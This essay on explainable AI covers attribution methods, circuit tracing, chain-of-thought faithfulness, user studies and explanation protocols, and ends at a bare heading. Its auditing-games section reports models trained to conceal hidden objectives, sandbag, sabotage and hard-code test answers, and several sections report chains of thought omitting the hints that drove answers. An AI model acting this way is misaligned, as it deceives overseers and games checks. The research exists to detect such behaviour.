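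The proof concerns the hardest cases, and real networks may be easier to judge. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They took 20 examples from each dataset and compared the attributions with what happened when they changed a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images, where the features were single pixels.

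This doesn't rule out explanation in general. Attributions are accurate for linear models, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. It is also possible to do without attributions and simply change the feature many times. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a test with n runs of the model never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/Lδ)ⁿ

Here δ is the largest change to the feature, ε is the smallest effect worth detecting, and L is a limit on how fast the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs detect the effect of a single pixel 92% of the time. For a watermark of ten pixels, the researchers estimate about 20,000 runs, so the number of runs rises steeply unless somebody already suspects a particular feature and can change it as a whole.

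At hospital A, the marker and the signs of disease tend to occur together. A faithful ranking of features puts the marker first for the marker model and the lung first for the lung model, but a stable ranking has to stay the same when the developer retrains and happens to get the other model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses this conflict to prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. A hospital can still have a faithful ranking for the model it runs today, but it shouldn't expect that ranking to hold after an update.

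All these failures can happen when everyone is honest. A party with a motive can also make explanations misleading, because an explanation can be plausible and still harmfully incorrect, as Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) point out in *AI safety*.

### Reading a network's internals

Some researchers try to trace a network's computation directly instead of inferring it from the network's outputs. In *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) work around superposition by building a more readable substitute for part of a language model.

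Language models of this kind have two main types of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers process the information at each position. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers from a large stock of features, up to 30 million of them for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The training penalised activity, so only about a hundred features are active at each position, and many correspond to concepts that people recognise. To explain a particular output, the researchers then

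1. run the prompt with the substitute in place of the MLP layers;
2. hold the attention layers to the pattern they followed in the original model, and add a correction wherever the substitute's result differs from the original's;
3. calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection;
4. remove the features and connections that hardly affect the output.

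The result is an attribution graph. In one example, the model completed the acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group" by writing "DAG" after the letter N. The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that favour their first letters in the right positions, and then to a feature that favours "DAG". "National" has almost no effect in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly influences which words the attention layers draw information from, which the method does not explain.

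The available figures measure different things, so it is hard to say how much of a computation such a graph recovers. Without the corrections, the substitute for an 18-layer model has the same most likely next token (a word or part of a word) as the original in about 50% of cases. This test was fairly demanding because it used prompts where the original was right but not very confident. With the corrections, the outputs match exactly by design. Each correction appears in the graph as an error with nothing leading into it, marking a part of the computation that remains unexplained. Removing the minor features shrinks the graph about tenfold and reduces the behaviour it explains by 20%, but the remaining graph often still has tens of thousands of connections.

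The substitute might also reach the right output by a different route from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by strengthening or weakening features in the original and checking whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted. They generally did, with some deviations. The test is partial because it covers only the features the researchers chose to disturb, but it is better evidence than a graph that merely looks convincing.

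Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claimed only that the graphs partially reveal a model's steps. Researchers have since worked on the gaps. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of why attention layers attend where they do. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a method that needs no substitute model, which removes the worry that the substitute works differently from the original model. According to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools, researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the original work.

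In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which takes a different approach. Their Jacobian lens translates a model's internal activity into words. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activity there would affect the final layer, at the same position or later in the text, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

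J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activity at layer ℓ and h_final is the activity at the last layer. Multiplying the current activity by J_ℓ and converting the result into word scores in the usual way gives a list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to write at some point, even if it never writes them. When the researchers told a model to count to five and introspect, the lens's list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

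Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the patterns the lens detects. When they suppressed these patterns, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at complex reasoning. Anthropic reports that the J-space affects performance on multi-step tasks but isn't involved in most of what the model does, such as recalling simple facts or using correct grammar. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. The basic lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

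The lens therefore seems to recover a small but important part of the computation. If radiologists applied it to a model that reads X-rays and the word "marker" never appeared, they could not conclude that the model ignored the marker.

### A language model's account of itself

People can read a chain of thought without special tools. It can also influence the answer, because a language model uses the text it has already written to produce each new word. But the answer can also depend on things that don't appear in the chain of thought.

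Researchers test whether a model's explanations are true to how it reached its answers by planting a hint in the prompt. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biases to prompts, for instance by attributing a suggested answer to an expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the models' answers shifted towards the bias while their explanations left it out. Those models are now old, but later studies have kept the basic design.

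In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained to reason at length mention the hints that influence their answers. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long and careful-looking explanation was no reassurance. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

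Young repeated the experiment in 2026 on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. This happened 10,276 times with the five text hints, and another language model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

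| What the hint claimed or contained | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Size made little difference.

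These rates are much higher than Chen and colleagues', but the two studies are hard to compare. Both tested DeepSeek-R1, which scored 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the studies, and that his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. Even on the same 10,276 cases, two methods of judging gave 69.7% and 82.6%, so none of these numbers can be taken as the faithfulness of chains of thought in general.

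Users may see only the final answer, and a keyword search found signs of the hint in only 28.6% of answers, compared with about 87.5% of chains of thought. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0.0% and 93.0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, which is more than a keyword count can support, since final answers are often brief. Still, a user who relied on the answer alone would usually not learn of the hint.

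### What a missing hint means

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a chain of thought can omit a hint without misdescribing anything. Any account in ordinary language must leave things out, because it compresses a computation spread across a huge network. They would call such an account incomplete, and reserve "unfaithful" for one that doesn't match the model's reasoning.

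They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose chains omitted the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then ran other tests on the same chains. When they replaced the whole chain with three dots, the answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings and 60% in one, so the text must have contributed to those answers. In another test, they trained the model to unlearn one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For one model, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer.

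Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains for the same question. If n of them switch to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among k chains is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 chains out of 20 mention the hint, the chance is 10% with one chain and 76% with ten. It will tend to rise with k whenever any chain mentions the hint, so a rise alone means little. The more interesting finding is that it rose for some hints and not others. With a professor's opinion, one model reached about 90% at 16 chains, though the other two stayed below 50%. With hints in metadata or in black squares beside the answer, extra chains hardly helped. The researchers conclude that many of the omissions are a matter of incompleteness. This is reasonable for the professor's opinion, but someone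 who reads a single chain will still be missing the reason for the answer.

They also found that a hint can influence the answer through text that never mentions the hint. The hint may lead the model to write an argument for the suggested answer, and that argument may then produce the answer. An engineer looking for a faulty step needs to know that this reasoning helped cause the answer, but the reasoning doesn't show why the model argued for that answer, which someone checking for bias needs to know. Much of the dispute over whether such reasoning is "faithful" seems to come from using that word both for causing the answer and for reporting why the model argued for it.

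### When the model needs the text

In the hint experiments, a model can adopt the suggested answer without working it out. Its chain of thought should matter more when it needs one to reach the answer. Suppose a language model has to calculate a drug dose from a patient's weight, kidney function and other prescriptions, and the calculation is too long to do without writing down intermediate results. A pharmacist who reads the chain may not learn why the model chose a particular formula, but she can still see if it used the wrong weight.

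Some evidence supports this view. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and Young reports that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors and checks whether they affect what the model writes next. It concludes that task difficulty influences whether the text plays a causal role or is mostly decoration. Baker and colleagues, whom Young also cites, argue that a chain of thought can help people detect misbehaviour even if it does not exactly mirror the computation.

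The argument holds only while the model needs the text and people can read it, which pressure for performance may put at risk. Even when the reasoning is complicated, a simple influence can also affect the answer without being written down. Every written step of the dose calculation could be correct even if the model picked its formula because of an irrelevant remark in the patient's notes.

Looking inside a model may reveal some of what its written reasoning omits. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes applied before the model began its chain of thought could predict whether it would use a hint, and they did so as well as a language model that read the entire chain. Probes applied after the chain did better than that reader. However, someone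 has to train a probe to detect a particular influence, whereas a person reading a chain of thought can notice a problem nobody expected.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a layer-by-layer Jacobian projection to put the internal activity behind each written token into words, then trains a classifier on the results to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. Wang, He and colleagues report that the method carries over to other datasets and types of model. But a classifier like this usually learns from chains already labelled as faithful or unfaithful, so people still have to decide whether a chain that leaves out a hint counts as faithful.

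## Do explanations help people find faults and judge when to rely on a system?

Most explanations of working systems go to engineers. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanation tools. These data scientists wanted to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs and to notice when incoming data had drifted from the training data. The others described how their organisations used explanations. The most common method was feature attribution, usually with Shapley values, and the results went mainly to the engineers who had built the model. Loan officers and content moderators saw explanations less often, and people affected by the model's decisions hardly ever did.

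The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. Some methods are too slow to run while a user waits, and some might let an outsider reconstruct private training data. Explanations also often conflicted with what experts in the field believed, so some organisations had an expert check each one before a user saw it. Bhatt and colleagues report that many organisations consider an explanation successful when it is close to an expert's intuition. This standard is risky because a plausible explanation may not be faithful to the model. Conflicts with expert beliefs are more useful when engineers treat them as signs of a possible fault.

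Researchers test whether explanations work by planting a fault in a dataset or a model and watching whether people discover it. Interviews can't establish this, though they can establish who uses explanations.

### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, first asked six data scientists at a large technology company what commonly goes wrong in their work. They then built six of these problems into an exercise in which a model uses 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average in the data, as a careless colleague might when filling in missing values. The model then predicted high incomes for 38-year-olds in particular, and the charts showed a spike at that age.

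Eleven data scientists worked through the exercise, six with a generalised additive model, whose charts show directly what each feature contributes, and five with SHAP. Four noticed something odd about age 38. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were three names for the same thing. They did better when a question pointed towards the problem, as when ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today. On average they found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any expression of confusion or suspicion. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

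Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it as ready for deployment as the other respondents did. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably. Many relied on their general experience or on the accuracy figures, and some in the earlier exercise had trusted SHAP because it was popular. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

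Everyone in these experiments had a tool, so the results can't show whether people would have found more or fewer problems without one. The choice of tool did matter, as people read the additive model's charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP's. Training may matter too. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of the ten practitioners could answer questions about a model using a new explanation tool, but they struggled with background ideas such as how common each class was to begin with. The researchers recommend well-designed tutorials even for experts. But Kaur and colleagues gave their participants tutorials, and few could correctly describe what the charts showed.

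### A shortcut that nobody suspected

Explanations would be especially valuable if they could alert a developer to a shortcut that nobody had thought to test for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether they can, using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

They marked one class of training images with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. On the hand X-rays, for instance, they pasted the tag onto every image of a child who had not reached puberty. To test whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added the mark to images it had put in other classes and counted how often it switched to the marked class. They treated a network as relying on the mark if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10%.

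When an image contained the tag, heat maps of the networks that relied on it highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, these maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps of the sound networks also tended to highlight the tag (0.46 to 0.61), although it had almost no effect on those networks' answers. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the earlier tests with randomised weights, was best at highlighting a real shortcut but also most prone to false alarms. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no edges to highlight.

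Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some were warned that the model might use irrelevant signals. Participants saw a ranking of the training images that most influenced the prediction, SmoothGrad heat maps, or the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly a model depends on a concept the investigator names, such as stripes. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

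| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rated the faulty model negatively. TCAV requires somebody to name the concept beforehand, so it can confirm a suspicion but is unlikely to create one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who had no warning. Their figures are slightly more encouraging, because unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while the control group rated the two equally. A drop from 4 to 3 might make a careful developer look again, though it probably wouldn't stop a release.

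*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) addresses the same problem with a measure that can compare all types of explanation methods, and argues that some methods may detect shortcuts nobody has identified yet. Heat maps did alert the researchers in the COVID-19 study to the markers, but they had set out to find shortcuts and knew enough about radiographs to realise that the markers shouldn't matter.

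### Auditing games

An engineer who seriously investigates a model tries several tools and follows up on anything strange. Auditing games test this kind of investigation. One team trains a hidden fault into a model, and another team has to find it without being told what it is.

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to pursue, and conceal, the aim of exploiting flaws in how its training was scored. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the aim, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. The teams did much better than Kaur and colleagues' data scientists, but they knew there was something to find. Such exercises are also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't take part again.

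Researchers have therefore begun to replace the human investigators with language models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), from Anthropic, describes an agent that found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours by questioning a model in hundreds of parallel conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools more systematically. They trained 56 versions of the Llama 3.3 70B model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or agreeing with users who are wrong, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had at most one extra tool per run. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and a run succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

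| What the investigator had besides chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the model to write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes many different openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated test conversations | 30.9% |
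| A way of pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to the model's internals. Tools that examine the internals helped with only some models. Five of these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models where the researchers had implanted the behaviour using documents that described it and had used the weaker form of training against confession. With the stronger form of training, the same tools made the investigator do slightly worse than with chat alone. In the hardest group of models, success averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

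The investigator often had the evidence but failed to use it. One of its tools was a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's overlapping patterns of activity into features that people can name. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the tests' expected answers. The autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

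In other cases, a clue was enough. With chat alone, the investigator discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it succeeded in 8. The autoencoder showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, and the investigator then asked the model about AI policy until the bias became clear. Two of the helpers that only write prompts did better, with 15 of 16. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence fits a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one. The same was true of the dog-breed classifier.

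These success rates probably shouldn't be applied to real faults. Ten guesses is generous, and a stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, might make better use of the internal tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results in such games can vary a lot with how researchers trained the fault into the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours would help with natural ones.

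Faults seem much harder to find when a model conceals them well. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to openly sabotage Anthropic, and did not accuse either of two harmless ones. By contrast, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to find models that were hiding their abilities. The team classified only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five after it was allowed to train them.

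An outside auditor may have much less access than these teams had. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audits medical models with planted flaws, and it can only submit inputs and read the predicted risk. The researchers made each flawed model respond in exactly the same form as its clean version, and they kept a record of every call in case the auditor tried to inspect the tool instead of testing the model. A hospital that has bought a closed model has similarly limited access, and could commission such an audit without the vendor's help.

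### People who receive advice

A radiologist can't run an audit for every patient. She has one image, a score and perhaps a heat map, and must decide whether to follow the score. Researchers usually study this situation by giving people a series of cases with advice from a model, showing explanations to only some of the people, and comparing how often each group gets the answer right.

Fok and Weld (2023) explain in *In Search of Verifiability* why many early studies gave the misleading impression that explanations help. The model in those studies was considerably more accurate than the people. Explanations raised people's accuracy, but never above the model's, so people might just have become more willing to agree with it. If a radiologist is right about 70% of images and a model about 90%, anything that makes her agree with the model more often will improve her results, including an empty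 explanation like the one at the library photocopier.

A stricter standard is complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either would alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested for this on three datasets, using a model about as accurate as the participants so that blind agreement would not improve their results. In tasks such as judging whether a review is positive and solving logic problems, people with the model's help did better than either people or the model alone. But they did just as well when they saw only the model's answer and its confidence, without an explanation. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong.

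Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict apartment prices with the help of a model, varying how many features the model used and whether people could see its workings. According to Kaur and colleagues' summary, people were better at working out what the model would predict when it used few features, but neither having few features nor seeing the workings changed how willing they were to follow it. Seeing the workings could even make people worse at noticing the model's mistakes, apparently because there was too much information to take in.

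One possible reason for these failures is that people don't think about the explanations. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) therefore studied cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them decide for themselves before they see the model's answer. Deciding first also guards against anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. Fok and Weld note that cognitive forcing makes people slower, demands more effort and can annoy them. For example, if a radiologist has to record her own diagnosis before she sees the model's score, the score no longer saves her the work of making one.

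Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) observe that people often follow AI advice too much or too little because they can't tell good advice from bad, and that explanations have rarely helped as much as expected.

### When an explanation makes the answer cheap to check

Fok and Weld make the best attempt to account for these results, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Suppose a model says there is a way through a maze. A person who doubts this has to solve the maze, but if the model also draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This is easier because finding a path may require trying a huge number of routes, while checking one only requires tracing it once. In experiments with mazes like this, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that highlighted paths did lead to complementary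 performance.

Suppose a model is right with probability a, and a person working alone is right with probability h. If the person can recognise a correct answer whenever the model gives one, and otherwise solves the problem unaided, the probability that they end up with the right answer is

a + (1 − a)h

Fok and Weld give the example of a model that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. Even a model this poor is useful if people can check its answers. If the images it gets wrong are no harder for people than the rest, someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with its help, and someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%. A much better model adds little to an expert's judgement if she cannot tell when it is wrong.

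To test the idea, Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier studies and classified each by whether the explanation let people verify the answer.

| | Person and model together beat either alone | They did, but also without the explanation | They did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed checking | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not allow checking | 0 | 3 | 21 |

Explanations failed to help with tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, predicting whether a borrower will repay and deciding how to treat sepsis. In most of these cases, people saw which features had influenced the model. The cases where explanations helped are the mazes, two sets of factual questions and two studies in which people could question a model about multiple-choice problems.

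This split may be less clear than it looks, because Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results had been published, and they acknowledge that checkability is a matter of degree. The studies also used different tasks. Anyone can confirm the answer to a maze, but nothing in a defendant's file can settle whether he will reoffend, so perhaps no explanation could have helped in the studies of reoffending. A better test would keep the task the same and change only how much the explanation helps with checking. Fok and Weld propose one in which people decide which of three exits is closest. They predict that drawing the shortest path to the recommended exit won't help, because people would still have to work out the paths to the other two, but that drawing the shortest paths to all three will.

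The account does explain why similar-looking explanations can have such different effects. A model that gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace can highlight the encyclopaedia sentence that states it, which is all the reader needs to check the answer. A model that wrongly classifies a film review as positive can highlight "the special effects wowed me". That phrase is in the review and may have influenced the model, but it doesn't show that the reviewer ended up hating the film. Written reasoning has also had mixed effects, helping people answer quiz questions but not predict share prices.

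Faithfulness matters less here than it does to a developer. A valid path through the maze proves the answer even if the model reached that answer another way. But a developer who wants to know whether the model will work on other mazes needs to know how it actually reaches its answers.

Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it depends on whether the system turns out to be right. Suppose a model gives identical advice on two loan applicants with identical details, and one repays while the other defaults. By the usual definition, a loan officer who followed the advice both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, though she had no way to tell the cases apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether she followed her own judgment or the model's according to which was more likely to be right, given what she knew. The usual definition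 still describes the outcome everyone would like, but it is a fair standard for a user only if she has some way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### What a radiologist can check

Suppose hospital A uses the classifier that relies entirely on the scanner's marker, and each score comes with a perfectly faithful heat map. Of the classifier's 500 flags, 450 are correct, and the heat map highlights the same corner every time. A radiologist who overruled every flag with a highlighted corner would reject 450 correct flags to remove 50 false ones. If she ignored the flags and read the images herself, the system would save her no work. The map therefore can't help her decide about any one patient, but the developer could see from a single glance at it that the model needs repair.

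A lung-based model could give her something to check. If the map outlines a small area where the model has detected an opacity, she can look there first. This check can confirm an opacity but can't rule one out, because there might be one outside the outlined area. Fok and Weld make the same point about mazes, where a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out.

How much time this saves depends on how often the flags are right. Suppose a full reading takes two minutes, a look at the outlined area takes ten seconds, and a visible opacity there is enough to confirm the flag. If 900 of 1,000 flags are correct, she confirms those in 2.5 hours and spends about 3.6 hours on the rest, while reading every image in full would take more than 33 hours. In the simulated Indiana screening programme, only about 13 of every thousand flags were correct. She would have to look at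 the outlined area and then read the full image for the other 987, which would bring the total to nearly 36 hours, longer than without the map. The map doesn't help her check an unflagged image, because no outline can show that the rest of the lung is healthy.

Even a correct outline may not settle the diagnosis, because an opacity can have causes other than pneumonia. A map can help her confirm what is in the image, but she may need information from outside it, such as a blood test or the patient's history, to tell these causes apart.

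The same reasoning applies to explanations that language models write, although Fok and Weld compiled their list in 2023, so it provides little evidence about current models. If a model warns a pharmacist that a patient is allergic to penicillin and quotes the medical record, she can find the entry in a few seconds. But if it tells her that the patient has no allergies, there is no entry to quote, and she has to read the record herself or trust the model.

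## What does it take for a person and a system to explain themselves to each other?

A pharmacist who catches a model misreading a patient's record can overrule it, but the model will probably misread similar records again. With two-way explanation, her objection would also reach the model and could change it.

Early work on machine explanations covered only half of this exchange. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Donald Michie argued that people can understand a machine's advice only if it fits a "human window", whose size depends on how much the brain can store and compute. He also sorted machine learning systems into three classes. A weak system only has to improve as it gets more data, and it may perform very well. A strong system must also communicate what it has learned in a form people understand, and an ultra-strong system must teach them to do the task better. The pneumonia classifier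 would be strong if radiologists could understand its rules, and ultra-strong if those rules made them better at reading radiographs.

Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* that Michie's scheme considers only communication from the machine to the human. By symmetry there should also be a "machine window", because a human's correction is wasted if the machine can't use it. An earlier position paper, *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022), argues that people and machines will need repeated exchanges on problems where neither has a complete answer.

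### Agents that predict and explain

Baskar and colleagues describe the human and the machine in the same way, as agents with five functions:

- PREDICT produces the agent's answer for a case, such as "pneumonia" for a radiograph.
- EXPLAIN produces its reason for that answer.
- LEARN updates its hypothesis, meaning its current view of how to do the task.
- MATCH decides whether two answers count as the same.
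- AGREE decides whether two reasons count as the same.

The classifier's hypothesis is its trained model, and the radiologist's is what she believes about chest disease. Each agent also keeps a record of the answers and reasons it has received and their sources. Baskar and colleagues do not specify what form a reason takes. If both agents use logical rules, AGREE can be a formal test of whether two rules are equivalent. If they give reasons in ordinary language, comparing them may require training a separate model.

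Six axioms state when an explanation is intelligible to the agent that receives it.

| | A human's explanation is intelligible to the machine if | A machine's explanation is intelligible to the human if |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | the machine ratifies it | the human ratifies it |
| Refutability | the machine refutes it | the human refutes it |
| Performance | it improves the machine's performance | it improves the human's performance |

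Refutation is on the list because finding fault with an argument usually takes some understanding. The axioms give sufficient but not necessary conditions, so a radiologist might understand an explanation without doing any of these things.

The agents communicate through a protocol called PXP, short for "predict and explain". One agent opens a session about a case by sending its answer and reason with the tag INIT. The other compares them with its own and replies with one of four tags, along with its current answer and reason.

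| | The reasons agree | The reasons disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The answers match | RATIFY | REVISE or REFUTE |
| The answers do not match | REVISE or REFUTE | REJECT |

If only the answers or only the reasons conflict, the receiver tries to learn from the message, then sends REVISE if its new answer and reason both agree with the sender's, and REFUTE otherwise. Either agent can end the session with the tag TERM. Two agents could refute each other forever, so a version called PXP(k) allows at most k repetitions.

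A session is one-way intelligible for an agent if that agent sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE tag and no REJECT tags. It is two-way intelligible if this is true of both agents. Baskar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a "lucky" machine that gets the right answer by chance and gives gibberish as its reason. The human keeps refuting the reason, and the machine keeps revising it into more gibberish. The session is one-way intelligible for the machine, because it keeps sending REVISE, but not for the human.

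### A radiologist objects

One of their examples comes from a system that classifies chest X-rays as Covid or not Covid. Neural networks estimate the probability of various findings in the image, and a decision tree combines these estimates into a classification. The explanation lists the conditions along the image's path through the tree.

For one image, the machine's opening message was "not Covid", based on a high probability of an enlarged heart and low probabilities of air-space opacification, emphysema, a collapsed lung and fibrosis. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation didn't mention an opacification in the right upper lobe that was consistent with Covid. Baskar and colleagues treat her objection as a REFUTE. The session then had to end because the system could not use her reply.

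The radiologist found the explanation intelligible under the refutability axiom, but the session doesn't meet the definition of one-way intelligibility because she sent neither RATIFY nor REVISE. Baskar and colleagues chose this stricter rule deliberately, because someone who refutes a mathematical proof and leaves may have found a bad step or may not have followed the proof, and would send the same tag either way. But the rule discards useful evidence here. Her comment named the finding and the lobe, which shows that she understood the machine's reasons well enough to notice what was missing.

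If the system could learn from her, the session might continue like this:

1. The machine adds her answer and reason to its data and updates its hypothesis.
2. Its new answer and reason agree with hers, so it sends REVISE.
3. She compares them with her own and sends RATIFY.
4. One of them sends TERM.

Her tags would then be REFUTE and RATIFY, the machine's would include REVISE, and the session would be two-way intelligible. The update is the difficult part, because the tree's reason, "low probability of opacification", came from a neural network's estimate, so adding a rule to the tree probably wouldn't fix the fault. It is a separate problem whether training can correct the network in response to an objection like hers.

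The protocol also has trouble with complete disagreement. If the radiologist thought the patient did have Covid, she would disagree with both the answer and the reason, and under the table she would have to send REJECT. That tag makes a session unintelligible, however clearly she explained herself. Baskar and colleagues don't apply this rule strictly. For five of the 30 images she reviewed, the radiologist marked the machine's answer as wrong and faulted its explanation. All five should be rejections according to the table, but they count only 2, along with 17 ratifications and 11 refutations. The number of intelligible sessions is 17 either way.

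PEIRS, a tool from the early 1990s that helped a pathologist interpret laboratory results, shows that the full exchange can work in practice. It displayed the rules behind each interpretation, and when he refuted one, it changed or added a rule to fit his correction. It began with about 200 rules and had 950 after about 120 working days, all through exchanges with a pathologist who had never programmed. By then both its interpretation and its reasons were right about 92% of the time, and it was interpreting around 500 reports a day. Unlike the X-ray system, PEIRS had readable rules, so a correction could be applied directly to the faulty one.

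### The protocol with a language model

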